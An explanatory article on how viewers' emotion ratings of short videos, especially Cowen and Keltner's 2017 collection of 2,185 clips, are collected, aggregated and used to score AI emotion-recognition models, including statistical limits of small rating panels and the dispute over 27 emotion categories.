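# Human emotion ratings of short videos as benchmarks for machine emotion recognition

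## What viewer-rating datasets record

A viewer-rating dataset is a collection of short videos and a record of what people said they felt while watching them. Psychologists made the first ones for laboratory research, because studying an emotion such as fear requires a reliable way to produce it in volunteers. Computer scientists later used these datasets to test whether an AI system, given only the video, can predict how people will respond to it. The best known collection, which the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner published in 2017, holds 2,185 clips, usually a few seconds long. The emotion recorded for a clip is called its label, a term that covers several different things.

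### Four meanings of a label

*Predicting the Emotional Impact of Movies* (Dellandréa, Huigsloot et al.) uses the term "intended emotion" for what a video's maker wants viewers to feel. If a clip shows a boy sledding off a snowy bank into a road, where a car misses him by a metre, the uploader probably meant it to be funny, or possibly meant it as a warning. Viewers may not feel that emotion, and Malandrakis (2011) points out that people judge a film partly by how well it produces the emotion its maker intended.

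The boy, who has not seen the car, may be grinning. His grin is an expressed emotion, and software that reads faces could classify it correctly and still be wrong about what the audience feels. Ratings of viewers' own feelings and ratings of characters' feelings can look identical to someone who hasn't seen the instructions given to participants. *The influence of interoceptive accuracy on the verbalization of emotions* covers two studies that used the same nine emotion words and the same seven-point scale. Participants rated their own feelings after a video in one study and the characters' feelings in the other.

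A viewer of the sledding clip may feel a jolt of fear and then relief. Viewer-rating datasets aim to record this evoked emotion. But a viewer who has watched many near misses may feel little and still know that the scene is frightening. Psychologists distinguish affective feeling (what I feel now) from semantic feeling (what I know people feel about such things). The instructions in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* give the example of a picture of an amusement park. Someone may feel no happiness when looking at it but still know that a trip there is a pleasant event.

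*Bumpy ride ahead* (Oz-Cohen, Berkovich and Meiran, 2024) describes an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which two groups judged whether stimuli were pleasant or unpleasant. The experimenters told one group to answer as most people would, regardless of their own feelings, and the other to report their own feelings, even when they knew most people would disagree. The first group gave the conventional answer more often, and a mathematical model of choices and reaction times also yielded different values for the two groups. Oz-Cohen and colleagues concede that this does not show that people told to report a feeling really do so. An online worker on the fifteenth clip of a batch probably sometimes answers from general knowledge. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, think that experience is very commonly confused with concept, and that most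 studies contain an unknown mixture of the two.

### Words and scales

All these datasets depend on self-report, a person's own statement of what he or she feels. Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, give two reasons for using it. First, no measure of behaviour or of bodily responses, such as heart rate, sweat or brain activity, yet separates emotions as finely as people's own reports do. Second, the main criterion for whether someone has an emotion is that person's experience, to which nobody else has direct access. They add that emotion researchers often object to the second argument but still use self-reports to check whether their physiological measures work.

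The same article lists several problems with rating scales. They are coarse and noisy, answers shift with the instructions and with the other items in the session, and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 7 to 8. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* treats a self-report as a choice among preset options, each of which fits the feeling more or less well. Someone who gets an unexpected gift from a close friend could reasonably pick "surprise" or "happiness", but a form that allows only one answer won't record the other.

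The options on rating forms come from two traditions in psychology. In *An argument for basic emotions*, Ekman (1992) held that emotions are separate and differ in their triggers, the behaviour that follows and physiology. He worked mainly with six: anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. He left open whether others, such as contempt, shame and awe, belonged on the list. A form in this tradition offers emotion categories, which are named emotions that the viewer ticks or leaves blank.

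The other tradition places every feeling in a continuous space. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, scaled 28 emotion adjectives and found that they fall roughly around a circle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°. Depression, sleepiness and relaxation fill the lower half. Two axes can locate any feeling on this circle, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Rating forms in this tradition have scales for valence and arousal, often running from 1 to 9, and some researchers add a scale for dominance, the sense of being in control.

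Fear, disgust and anger are all very unpleasant and highly activated, so they sit close together in Russell's valence-arousal space. Dellandréa and colleagues cite this overlap as a reason for adding a separate fear label to a film-prediction contest that already used valence and arousal. A list of categories separates these emotions but doesn't record their intensity, so if a viewer ticks "fear" for two clips, the ratings don't show which was more frightening.

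Lin and colleagues point out that Ekman's categories are based on how people produce and recognize facial expressions, and Russell's circle mostly on the meanings of words (his paper did include one comparison with people's reported feelings). Neither began with people watching videos, so either set of options may not suit what viewers feel.

### From many answers to one label

Viewers disagree, but a dataset normally has to combine their answers into one entry per clip. Suppose ten people watch the sledding clip and can each tick any number of categories. Six tick fear, five tick relief, and three tick amusement.

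The simplest summary is the majority label, the category with the most ticks, which here is "fear". It omits relief and amusement, and it is fragile, since one fewer tick for fear would have produced a tie with relief. Selection shares, the fractions of raters who chose each category, keep more information. This clip gets 0.6 for fear, 0.5 for relief and 0.3 for amusement. However, shares don't record which categories the same person chose. Ten people of whom several felt fear and then relief can produce the same shares as ten people among whom mostly different people felt each emotion.

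Ratings on affective scales are usually summarized by their mean. If five viewers find a video of a near miss thrilling and rate its valence 8, while five others feel sick and rate it 2, the mean is 5, the same as ten indifferent viewers would produce. This probably happens in real datasets too. In *One-Minute Silent Video Clips*, Kosonogov, Efimov and colleagues (2025) had 30 people rate each of 160 videos and found some with neutral average valence but high arousal. They suspect these videos evoked mixed feelings, and suggest that future studies ask about positive and negative feelings separately.

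Panels are often small. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, a re-analysis of Cowen and Keltner's ratings, 9 to 17 people judged each clip on the categories and 9 judged it on the scales. If half of all possible viewers would tick "fear", the share who tick it in a random panel of 9 will typically differ from 50% by about 17 percentage points.

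The distribution of viewers' emotion ratings varies considerably from video to video. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) show one video with amusement at 79%, surprise at 21%, awkwardness and romance at 14% each, and empathic pain at 7%. These percentages fit a panel of fourteen, in which 7% is one person. In another video, awe and entrancement tie at 36%, so there is no majority label. They kept the whole distribution for models to learn, and argue that keeping only the videos on which people agreed would have left a small dataset.

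Dellandréa and colleagues, by contrast, call what most of an audience feels the expected emotion, and consider it objective because it reflects a "more-or-less unanimous response". This is reasonable for a clip like the one with 79% amusement, but it is hard to see what the unanimous response to the awe clip would be.

### Film and picture sets before 2017

Laboratory psychologists had limited disagreement among viewers by choosing films that caused little of it. In the 1990s James Gross and Robert Levenson reviewed more than 250 films, showed a selection to 494 people and kept 16, two for each of eight states: amusement, anger, contentment, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. *A film set for the elicitation of emotion in research* (Gilman, Shaheen and colleagues, 2017) still used their method of combining mean intensity with a "hit rate", the percentage of viewers who rate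 the target emotion at least one point above every other. A film scores well on that measure if it produces one strong feeling and little else, which suits experimenters who need to induce a particular emotion.

Other datasets followed the same general plan or used rating scales. The International Affective Picture System, for years the standard source of emotional photographs, contains 1,195 images rated for valence, arousal and dominance (Kurdi, 2016). FilmStim, from 2010, contains 70 film excerpts of one to seven minutes, with ten for each of six emotions and ten neutral. Its makers asked fifty film experts to recall suitable scenes, then had 364 people rate the excerpts.

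DEAP's *Dataset Summary* describes 120 one-minute extracts from music videos, each rated by 14 to 16 volunteers. Another 32 people watched 40 of the videos while instruments recorded their brain activity and other bodily signals. The researchers had picked each video to evoke an emotion in a particular quadrant of the valence-arousal space, but the average rating sometimes fell in a different quadrant.

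These sets were adequate for laboratory studies but are too small to test modern models. If a model gets half of FilmStim's 70 excerpts right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 12 percentage points either way, and setting aside some excerpts for training would widen it. Pooling the sets would not have helped much, because when Gilman and colleagues catalogued validated film clips from four decades of research, they found 295 clips in 24 articles.

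Baveye, Dellandréa and colleagues observe in *LIRIS-ACCEDE* that the early film excerpts also fail to cover the range of emotions that films produce, because researchers picked them for strong emotions. A model could do well on these excerpts by telling a revolting scene from a comic one. Baveye and colleagues also object to putting one label on several minutes of film, since an emotion may last seconds. Because of copyright, many collections stayed private or were shared only as lists of links that went dead. Most groups therefore tested their models on their own data with their own labels, and not always carefully. One study randomly split 206 scenes from 24 films into training and test sets, so most of the films had scenes in both, which inflated the result.

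Baveye and colleagues built the one large dataset, with 9,800 excerpts of 8 to 12 seconds from 160 freely licensed films. Online raters compared two excerpts at a time and chose the one that conveyed stronger valence or arousal. The researchers used these choices to rank the whole collection on each scale, but the rankings cannot be used to test whether a model can distinguish fear from disgust.

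### Scoring a model against reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Computer scientists call the reference answers ground truth. The term suits photographs of animals, because whether an animal is a cat doesn't depend on how an annotator labelled it. The sledding clip, however, has no correct answer independent of what the panel reported. A score on a viewer-rating benchmark therefore measures agreement with one group's answers to one question, summarised in one particular way.

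Perfect accuracy may therefore be the wrong standard. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* used videos that earlier viewers had validated as producing one of five states. New viewers chose the validated category 71.4% of the time (63.9% for the fear videos), compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A system that named the validated category every time would still have disagreed with more than a quarter of the individual answers, so researchers often compare a model with human agreement, meaning how closely one group of raters matches another on the same clips.

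Mazeika and colleagues count a model as right if its first choice is among the three strongest emotions in the viewers' responses. The same outputs would score lower if only the strongest emotion counted. The researchers also warn that their annotations do not represent viewers across cultures, or any individual viewer, and discourage using the annotations in deployed products.

*StimuVAR* (2024) describes a clip in which a skateboarder does a trick and then collides with a cyclist. The clip's single label is "empathic pain", meaning distress at another person's hurt. Of four existing video language models, two answered "excitement", apparently because of the stunts, and two answered "relief", because a man comes to help. All four answers count as wrong. The "excitement" answers seem to miss the accident, but some viewers may well have felt relief. How wrong "relief" is depends on how many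 viewers reported it, which the single label does not record.

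## The Cowen and Keltner collection of 2,185 clips

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner gathered their clips to find out how many kinds of emotion people report feeling. In *Mapping the passions* (2019), his doctoral dissertation, Cowen argues that most earlier experiments could not have answered this, because they used ten or fewer stimuli and asked about five or six emotions at most. Participants could not report an emotion that wasn't listed on the form. And if an experimenter shows only textbook cases, such as an infected wound for disgust and a lunging dog for fear, the two emotions will look sharply separate even if ordinary feelings vary gradually between them.

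Cowen and Keltner therefore wanted thousands of varied clips, a long list of emotion words and several ways of answering. They published the study as *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). Other psychologists dispute the analysis behind the number 27, but the ratings, which AI researchers now use as an answer key, do not depend on that analysis.

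### From emotion words to clips

Cowen and Keltner began with 34 emotion categories taken from the lists of prominent theorists. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) gives them in full. Fifteen are more or less pleasant: joy, amusement, excitement, satisfaction, relief, calmness, pride, triumph, admiration, awe, aesthetic appreciation, nostalgia, adoration, romance and sexual desire. Thirteen are mostly unpleasant: fear, horror, anxiety, disgust, anger, contempt, envy, guilt, sadness, disappointment, empathic pain, awkwardness and boredom. The other six, which could go either way, are surprise, interest, confusion, entrancement, craving and sympathy.

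The list includes five of the six basic emotions under their usual names. In place of happiness, it has joy, amusement, satisfaction and several other pleasant states. It separates fear from anxiety and horror, but has no entry for shame, gratitude or love. This is a little odd, since Cowen counts all three among the states that English speakers distinguish, based on an experiment in which 757 people judged the similarity of 600 emotion words. A viewer who felt grateful after watching a rescue would have had to choose relief, admiration or another related emotion.

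According to Lin and colleagues, Cowen and Keltner found the clips by writing keywords for each category and entering them into search engines and other websites. The clips came from Reddit, Google Images and Tumblr, and they last between 1 and 20 seconds, about 5 on average. They show births, marriage proposals, animals, art, landscapes, warfare, sport, accidents and near misses. In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) count 2,181 unique clips among the 2,185, so four are apparently duplicates.

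Each clip's label came from the raters' responses, not from the keyword used to find it. If a search for "awe" turned up a waterfall and the raters found it boring, the clip counts as boring. But the list of search words still determined which clips were included. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life* (Han, The COVID-Dynamic Team and Adolphs, 2024) describes the clips as targeting 34 pre-defined categories, which affects what a test on them can measure.

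The number of clips for each emotion reflects what those websites held and how long the search for each word lasted, so it doesn't measure how often people feel awe or disgust. A model's average score over all the clips depends on this mix of emotions.

The search probably also favoured clear cases. A website returns a clip for an emotion word because somebody used that word in its title, tags or caption, and people seldom label footage that way when they are unsure what it makes them feel. Such a bias would reproduce some of the problem Cowen himself complained about in textbook stimuli, though 2,185 clips leave far more room for in-between cases than ten do. For a later study of music, he and his colleagues asked people for 1,841 pieces that evoke particular emotions, then checked the results on another 327 gathered to cover different levels of valence and arousal. The video study had no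 comparable second set, so it is unknown how people would rate clips collected without a list of emotions.

### Four answer forms

The raters were 853 English-speaking people in the United States, 403 of them women, with a mean age of 36. They watched the clips online and described their reactions on one of four forms:

- The category form listed all 34 emotions. Raters ticked every one that applied, and had to tick at least one.
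- A shorter form offered only the basic six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.
- The free-response form let people describe the feeling in their own words.
- The last form had 14 scales, each running from 1 to 9 with 5 as the neutral point.

*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), a re-analysis of the ratings, lists the 14 scales: approach, arousal, attention, certainty, commitment, control, dominance, effort, fairness, identity, obstruction, safety, upswing and valence. Valence, arousal and dominance had long been standard. Many of the others come from appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event, such as how safe or fair it is, or how much control somebody has over it.

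Three of the forms produced the following numbers of responses.

| Form | Responses | Average per clip |
|---|---|---|
| 34 categories | 27,660 | 12.7 |
| Free response | 19,710 | 9.0 |
| 14 scales | 276,696 | 9.0 on each scale |

The last total looks much larger only because a person who rated one clip on the scales gave 14 answers.

According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, a participant rated 30 clips on the category form or 12 on the scales. The totals fit this exactly, since 27,660 is 922 sets of 30 clips, and 276,696 is 1,647 sets of 12 clips with 14 answers each. The whole study had 853 participants, so the average across these two forms is about three sets per person. This slightly affects the quality of the labels, because people differ in how freely they tick boxes, and a rater who ticks "interest" for nearly everything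 adds that vote to nearly all 30 clips in each set.

The rule that raters tick at least one category also forced people who felt nothing in particular about a clip to choose boredom, calmness or perhaps interest, because the form had no box for their response. On the scales, the same people could answer 5 throughout.

It is also not certain whether raters only ticked categories or also scored their strength. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches* treats the category answers as yes or no. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* reports that Cowen and Keltner converted the answers to 0 or 1 before averaging, and uses an unconverted version in which each clip has an average between 0 and 100 for every category. Horikawa and colleagues likewise describe the proportion of raters who gave a category a "non-zero" score, which suggests that raters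 scored strength. If six of twelve raters score fear at 90 and the other six at 0, the share of raters selecting fear is 0.5 and the mean strength is 45. If the first six score it at 20 instead, the share is still 0.5 but the mean strength is 10. A study that tests a model on "the Cowen and Keltner ratings" should therefore specify which version it used.

### How far the raters agreed

Cowen and Keltner found that 75% of clips had at least one category that more raters chose than would be expected by chance. Agreement averaged 54%, compared with 27% for simulated raters who chose at random but used each category as often as the real raters had.

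The chance figure looks high for a list of 34 words, presumably because it is based on whichever category gets the most agreement for each clip. When a dozen raters can each tick several of the 34 categories, some category will get three or so ticks by luck, and three out of twelve is 25%. The 54% figure is about twice that. It also means that on a typical clip a little under half the raters did not tick the most-chosen category.

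The other quarter of the collection, roughly 550 clips, had no category with statistically significant agreement. Viewers may still have reacted similarly to those clips. Suppose twelve people all find a clip frightening, and four tick fear, four anxiety and four horror. Each category has a share of 33%, barely above chance, although everyone had much the same experience. Allowing several ticks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because many people will stop after the first word that fits. A long list of categories records finer distinctions between feelings, which also makes people appear to disagree more.

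*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches* gives a much lower figure for agreement, which other researchers could easily misread. The paper labels each clip with its highest-rated category and keeps only categories that came top in at least 2.9% of clips (one in 34). Nine categories qualified: adoration, aesthetic appreciation, anxiety, awe, disgust, fear, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. They covered 908 clips, or 41.6% of the collection, which the paper presents as the proportion that "elicited concordance with a single folk emotion category". But the threshold measures how many clips share a top category, and has little to do with how well raters agreed on any one clip. A clip that all twelve raters found boring would still be excluded if boredom came top in few other clips. The 41.6% is better evidence of how unevenly the collection covers the 34 categories, since 25 of them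 came top in too few clips to meet a fairly low threshold.

### What twelve raters can settle

Agreement of about one half is also where a small panel is least precise. If a fraction *p* of all possible viewers would tick a category, the share in a random panel of *n* viewers has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error is the typical distance between the panel's share and the true one. For a true share of one half and twelve raters it is

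√(0.5 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. In practice, about six in ten such panels would produce five, six or seven ticks. One panel in five would produce four or fewer, and another one in five would produce eight or more. So a share of 33% for one clip and 67% for another can easily come from two clips that affect the public identically.

Even for the largest panels in the collection, which have 17 raters, the standard error is still 0.12. Reducing it to 0.05 would require 100 raters per clip, or about 218,500 category responses instead of 27,660. The error is smaller for rare responses, but if the true share is 0.1, a panel of 12 has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the share itself.

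The problem is worse when a benchmark depends on which emotion raters chose most often. Suppose 50% of all viewers would tick fear for a clip and 40% would tick anxiety, and assume for simplicity that the two choices are independent. A panel of twelve would correctly put fear ahead only 62% of the time; it would put anxiety ahead 24% of the time and produce a tie 14% of the time. Two independent panels would give the same result (fear ahead, anxiety ahead or a tie) slightly less than half the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 140 raters.

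A model that predicted the true shares exactly would answer "fear" for every clip of this kind, and a benchmark built on the panel's top category would mark it wrong on at least a quarter of them. The benchmark's designers could reduce this problem by giving credit for any of the top few emotions or by scoring the whole set of shares. They could also leave out clips whose top two categories are within a few ticks of each other, but this would remove the mixed cases that make the collection interesting.

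Scoring by correlation avoids the problem of the single top label, but the noise still sets a ceiling. Suppose the true shares for amusement average 15% across all clips and have a standard deviation of 15 points. With twelve raters per clip, sampling adds a variance of about 0.00875 to the true variance of 0.0225. The highest correlation that a perfect model could expect with the published shares is then

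√(0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.00875)) ≈ 0.85.

For a rarer emotion with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the ceiling falls to about 0.73. A model that scores 0.80 on amusement and 0.65 on the rarer emotion is about equally close to the ceiling for each, so its higher score on amusement does not mean that it recognizes amusement better.

The collection can still be used to compare models, because errors on single clips largely cancel over 2,185 clips, and two models tested on the same shares are scored against the same noise. But an apparent mistake by a model on a single clip will often be an error in the panel's ratings.

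### Predicting one form from another

Cowen and Keltner had the same clips rated on both categories and scales to find out whether either kind of rating makes the other unnecessary. If fear is just a mixture of low valence, high arousal and low safety, a clip's 14 scale ratings should be enough to predict how many people ticked fear.

*Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018) reports that the 34 categories largely captured the information in the 14 scales, but the scales to a large extent could not account for the categories. For this comparison, Cowen and Keltner used "explainable variance", the part of the variation between clips that would recur with a fresh panel. They left sampling noise out of the denominator because no prediction could be expected to capture it.

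This could be because different emotions can have similar ratings on the scales. If most raters ticked disgust, the clip was almost certainly unpleasant, and you can guess its ratings on several other scales as well. But a puppy and a passionate kiss might both score as pleasant, safe and worth approaching, and you can't tell from those scores which clip made people tick adoration and which sexual desire.

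The result is somewhat more convincing because different people filled in the two forms. If the same person had ticked fear and then rated the clip as unsafe, the match might only show that people like to be consistent. But some of the asymmetry could arise because 34 category scores can hold more information than 14 scale ratings, and because the category panels were larger. A different set of scales might also capture what these 14 missed.

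*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches* independently tested how much the scales reveal about a clip's category. It trained a neural network to predict the top category from the 14 average ratings, using the 908 clips in the nine well-filled categories. The network was right 47% of the time, against 11% for guessing, so the scales evidently carry a good deal of information about the category. Some of the errors must come from the labels, because a second panel of a dozen raters would often have chosen a different top category.

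The form with the basic six emotions performed worst. Across his studies of experience and expression, Cowen estimates that these six capture at most 30% of the explainable variance. An AI system that sorts viewers' reactions into these six classes can therefore classify every reaction correctly and still miss most of the differences that viewers reliably report, at least on clips chosen to cover 34 emotions.

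### Short, silent and American

The clips have no soundtrack, and Horikawa and colleagues also showed them without sound when they later recorded viewers' brain activity. One advantage is that viewers cannot react to music that a model never receives. But sound often determines what a scene means. Viewers might well find the sledding near miss described earlier amusing if they heard friends laughing, but probably not if they heard a parent screaming. A good score on this collection does not show whether a model can use speech, tone of voice or music, and a model that accepts sound cannot benefit from it here.

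Five seconds is long enough to evoke disgust, and using such short clips partly answers the objection of Baveye and colleagues to putting one label on several minutes of film. But it is a short time in which to evoke guilt, envy or contempt. Guilt normally requires that you have done something, envy that you compare yourself with someone, and contempt that you have formed a view of a person. Horikawa and colleagues note that relatively few clips evoke these three emotions. The rating form still lists them, so every clip has a share for each, mostly at or near zero. A model that predicts no guilt for any clip will be almost perfectly accurate on guilt, so averaging per-category accuracy over all 34 categories would overstate its performance. Correlation can instead understate how well a model does on these categories, because a handful of stray ticks make up most of the variation to be predicted.

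All 853 raters lived in the United States and spoke English. This may matter little for a clip of a man falling off a cliff, but it matters more for nostalgia, one of the nine categories that rank first often enough to pass the 2.9% threshold. The raters were about 36 on average, so the nostalgia label largely reflects what makes Americans born around 1980 nostalgic. A model that predicts it well has learned associations from that generation's childhood, which a teenager in Lagos or a pensioner in Osaka doesn't share. Other researchers have since collected reactions to the same clips abroad, but the standard ratings are still the American ones.

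The sources of the clips include Reddit and Tumblr, where popular clips circulate widely with titles and comments, so some raters had probably seen a few of them before. Today's AI models train on large amounts of material from the public web and may have been exposed to both the clips and people's reactions to them. A high score could therefore partly reflect memory, a problem Cowen and Keltner had no reason to worry about in 2017. Testing the same models on newly filmed clips would be the obvious way to find out.

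### Averages and access

The public ratings include only averages, with one number per clip for each category and each scale. Without individual answers, researchers can't tell which emotions the same person felt together, split a panel in half to measure human agreement themselves, correct for raters who tick every category, or see whether men and women responded differently.

The loss is greater for the scales. The standard error of a selection share can be calculated from the share and the number of raters, because each answer is yes or no. The standard error of a mean rating also depends on how spread out the answers were, which a file of averages doesn't show. If five of nine raters answer 2 and four answer 8, the standard error is about one point, but if all nine answer 5, it is zero.

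Another sample of raters, 12 per clip, judged whether each of 73 semantic features was present, yes or no. These judgments help to separate emotion from content. If a model predicts awe no better than these features alone do, it may be doing little more than recognizing content such as mountains. The public data from the brain-recording study also include its labels for all 2,185 stimuli, along with the processed recordings.

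The abstract of *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* offers the video library and an interactive map "to advance the science of emotion". Each clip appears on the map as a letter for its strongest emotion, coloured to reflect its blend of emotions and placed near clips that produced similar reactions. Pointing at a letter plays the clip. The abstract mentions no licence. Han and colleagues showed the same clips to new participants in work published in 2024, and *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures* compared human ratings of them with those of AI models in 2025, so researchers outside the original team could still get the files years after publication. Cowen and Keltner found the clips online, and the people who filmed them presumably keep the copyright even if researchers have permission to use them. A company would need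 to look into ownership before training a commercial product on the collection.

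## Twenty-seven categories or three dimensions

Cowen and Keltner gave their raters 34 emotion words and concluded that the answers contained 27 distinguishable kinds of feeling. Seven years later Han and colleagues showed people about a thousand of the same clips and concluded that three dimensions were enough. The dispute affects how to score a model on the ratings, because if the raters' choice between "fear" and "horror" carries no information, confusing the two should not count as an error.

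### Counting the distinctions that replicate

Suppose two emotion words mean the same thing to viewers. The choice between them on any one clip is then a matter of chance, and a fresh set of raters would not repeat it. If the words mean different things, fresh raters should lean towards the same word on the same clips. Cowen and Keltner's method, split-half canonical correlation analysis, turns this idea into a count:

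1. Divide the raters of each clip into two halves, which gives about six people per half.
2. For each half, make a table with one row per clip and one column per label, filled with selection shares. Call the tables *X* and *Y*.
3. Look for a set of weights *a* for the labels in *X*, and another set *b* for the labels in *Y*, that make the two weighted sums agree as closely as possible across the clips.
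4. Look for the next best pair of weighted sums, which must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continue until the labels run out.
5. Count the combinations that still hold up in raters whose answers did not help to choose the weights.

The quantity to maximize in step 3 is an ordinary correlation:

corr(*Xa*, *Yb*) = cov(*Xa*, *Yb*) / √(var(*Xa*) × var(*Yb*)).

Step 5 is necessary because 34 adjustable weights on each side will always produce some agreement by chance. Cowen's dissertation describes how he did this check in related studies. He left out one rater, found the combinations from everyone else's answers, and calculated the missing rater's score on each. He then correlated those scores with the average ratings, after removing what the earlier combinations explained. He repeated this for every rater and counted a combination if the correlations were consistently above zero.

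Cowen and Keltner analyzed the clip ratings in two ways. They ran the split-half comparison of the category ratings, which gave 24 to 26 dimensions according to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*. They also matched the category ratings against other raters' free responses, and the 27 in the title apparently comes from this comparison. Cowen calls 27 a lower bound, since other kinds of stimuli might bring out other emotions.

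Each of the 27 dimensions corresponds to a different one of the original labels. The seven labels without a dimension of their own are contempt, disappointment, envy, guilt, pride, sympathy and triumph. The lack of a separate dimension is weak evidence about those emotions in general, because few of the clips evoke guilt, envy or contempt, and a distinction can't replicate without enough clips that evoke the emotion.

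### Three labels, three different counts

To see what the method picks up, suppose the form has only three labels: fear, horror and nostalgia. For each label, real differences between clips give the shares in a half-panel a variance of 4, in arbitrary units, and chance in who was on the panel adds another 4. Clips that frighten people usually horrify them too, so the true shares for fear and horror have a correlation of 0.75, which makes their covariance 3. Nostalgia is uncorrelated with both.

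The sum of the fear and horror shares has a real variance of 4 + 4 + 2 × 3 = 14. Luck adds 8, so the sums from the two halves correlate at 14/22, or 0.64, compared with 4/8, or 0.50, for nostalgia alone. The difference between the fear and horror shares has a real variance of only 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. Luck still adds 8, so the differences from the two halves correlate at 2/10, or 0.20.

That last correlation is low, but across 2,185 clips, unrelated quantities typically correlate at only about 0.02, positive or negative. The difference between fear and horror is therefore clearly real, and the method counts three dimensions. If viewers had used the two words interchangeably, the correlation would have been zero and the count two.

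Factor analysis, the more traditional technique, uses the correlations between labels within one set of ratings to identify a few underlying factors that make groups of labels rise and fall together. Principal component analysis, a close relative, finds the combinations of labels that account for the most variance. Researchers then need a rule for how many combinations to keep. A common rule is to keep every combination with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single label does. The table applies this rule to the full panels, in which the variation due to luck is half as large.

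| Combination | Correlation between halves | Eigenvalue | Part of the real variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear plus horror | 0.64 | 1.5 | 58% |
| Nostalgia | 0.50 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Fear minus horror | 0.20 | 0.5 | 8% |

The eigenvalue rule keeps only the combination fear plus horror. Nostalgia fails because it is unrelated to the other labels and so accounts for exactly one label's worth of variance, however well the raters agree about it. A third researcher might keep enough combinations to cover 90% of the real variation, which would be two. The same ratings have now given three, one and two dimensions under different rules, all calculated correctly.

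### The exchange with Barrett and colleagues

In 2018 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that people construct emotions from more general ingredients, published a criticism of the study with three colleagues. As Lin and colleagues summarize it, the criticism is that the split-half method tends to show how well the ratings fit the categories the experimenters supplied, and may not uncover the underlying psychological dimensions. Barrett and colleagues called the approach confirmatory. They would have preferred continuous ratings for every emotion word, followed by a conventional analysis that keeps the dimensions with eigenvalues above 1.

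Cowen and Keltner replied that canonical correlation analysis is unsupervised, meaning that researchers do not specify which dimensions it should find. They also rejected the eigenvalue rule, for the reason illustrated by the nostalgia example above. Conventional factor analysis does not account for how reliably people report each item, so it cannot show whether people report a category such as awe differently from every other category.

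In his dissertation, Cowen also argues that two ratings can be correlated because of an individual rater's habit, and that factor analysis of a single set of ratings can make this noise look like a pattern in what viewers feel. He gives the example of a rater who reports both pleasantness and a wish to approach whenever a voice resembles the rater's own. The two ratings will be correlated for that person, but other raters won't repeat them for the same voices. Comparing ratings from separate groups of raters filters out such habits.

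Cowen and Keltner seem to be right on the narrow question of whether the method is unsupervised, because it does not simply return the labels it starts with. Seven of the 34 labels dropped out for the clips. In a later study of music, Cowen and colleagues used a closely related method, and 28 emotion labels yielded only 13 dimensions shared by American and Chinese listeners.

The reply does not resolve the broader worry about preconceptions, though, because the analysis could only recombine the 34 category ratings. It could not have found a dimension for gratitude, which was missing from the form, or more than 34 dimensions in total. The free responses help, since people who were not looking at the 34 boxes drew many of the same distinctions. But matching those responses to the category ratings again limits the analysis to 34 dimensions. Comparing two halves of the free responses with each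 other would be a better test of how much the list mattered.

Counting emotions by statistical significance is also slightly awkward. With ten times as many clips, a difference between two labels that is now too faint to detect would become significant, and the count would rise even though people's feelings had not changed.

### Dimensions, clusters and concepts

Part of the disagreement was about what the 27 are. Barrett and colleagues had described the result as 27 emotion clusters. Cowen and Keltner answered that they had found dimensions, and that people who argue about "discrete" and "dimensional" emotions usually run three questions together:

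- Dimensionality is the number of distinct varieties of emotion needed to describe how responses differ.
- Structure is the way responses are spread along those dimensions, whether in separate clumps or in continuous gradients.
- Conceptualization is the choice of concepts that best describe the responses, for example named emotions or general properties such as valence and arousal.

Colour illustrates why an answer to the first of these questions doesn't settle the other two. Lin and colleagues use it as their example of a psychological space, with three dimensions because people with normal vision can match any colour by mixing three primaries. The rainbow has no gap between green and blue, but people still find the names useful.

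Cowen and Keltner conclude that the clips evoke at least 27 categories of emotion, that the boundaries between them are mostly gradients, and that named emotions describe the responses better than scales do. They base the last conclusion on the comparison described in the previous section, in which the categories predicted the scales better than the scales predicted the categories. *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* traces gradients between similar emotions, including one from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust and another from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe, with many clips lying partway along them.

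The evidence for gradients is partly visual. On the interactive map, clips with mixed labels fill the space between clips with purer ones. Cowen and Keltner drew the map with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping each clip as close as possible to its nearest neighbours. Lin and colleagues consider t-SNE a visualization tool that is unsuited to strong claims, and warn that the result depends on the settings and can distort distances across the map as a whole.

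A gradient could also be an artifact of averaging. Selection shares don't show whether every viewer felt something between fear and disgust, or half felt only fear and half only disgust.

Cowen's group tested for this in a study of vocal bursts, wordless sounds such as laughs, gasps and growls. The supplement, *Mapping vocal emotion*, describes 2,032 of these sounds. Twelve people matched each sound to one of 30 emotions, and nine others rated it on 13 scales such as valence and safety. Among sounds that most people heard as anger, those with more votes for pain also had scale ratings closer to those of pain.

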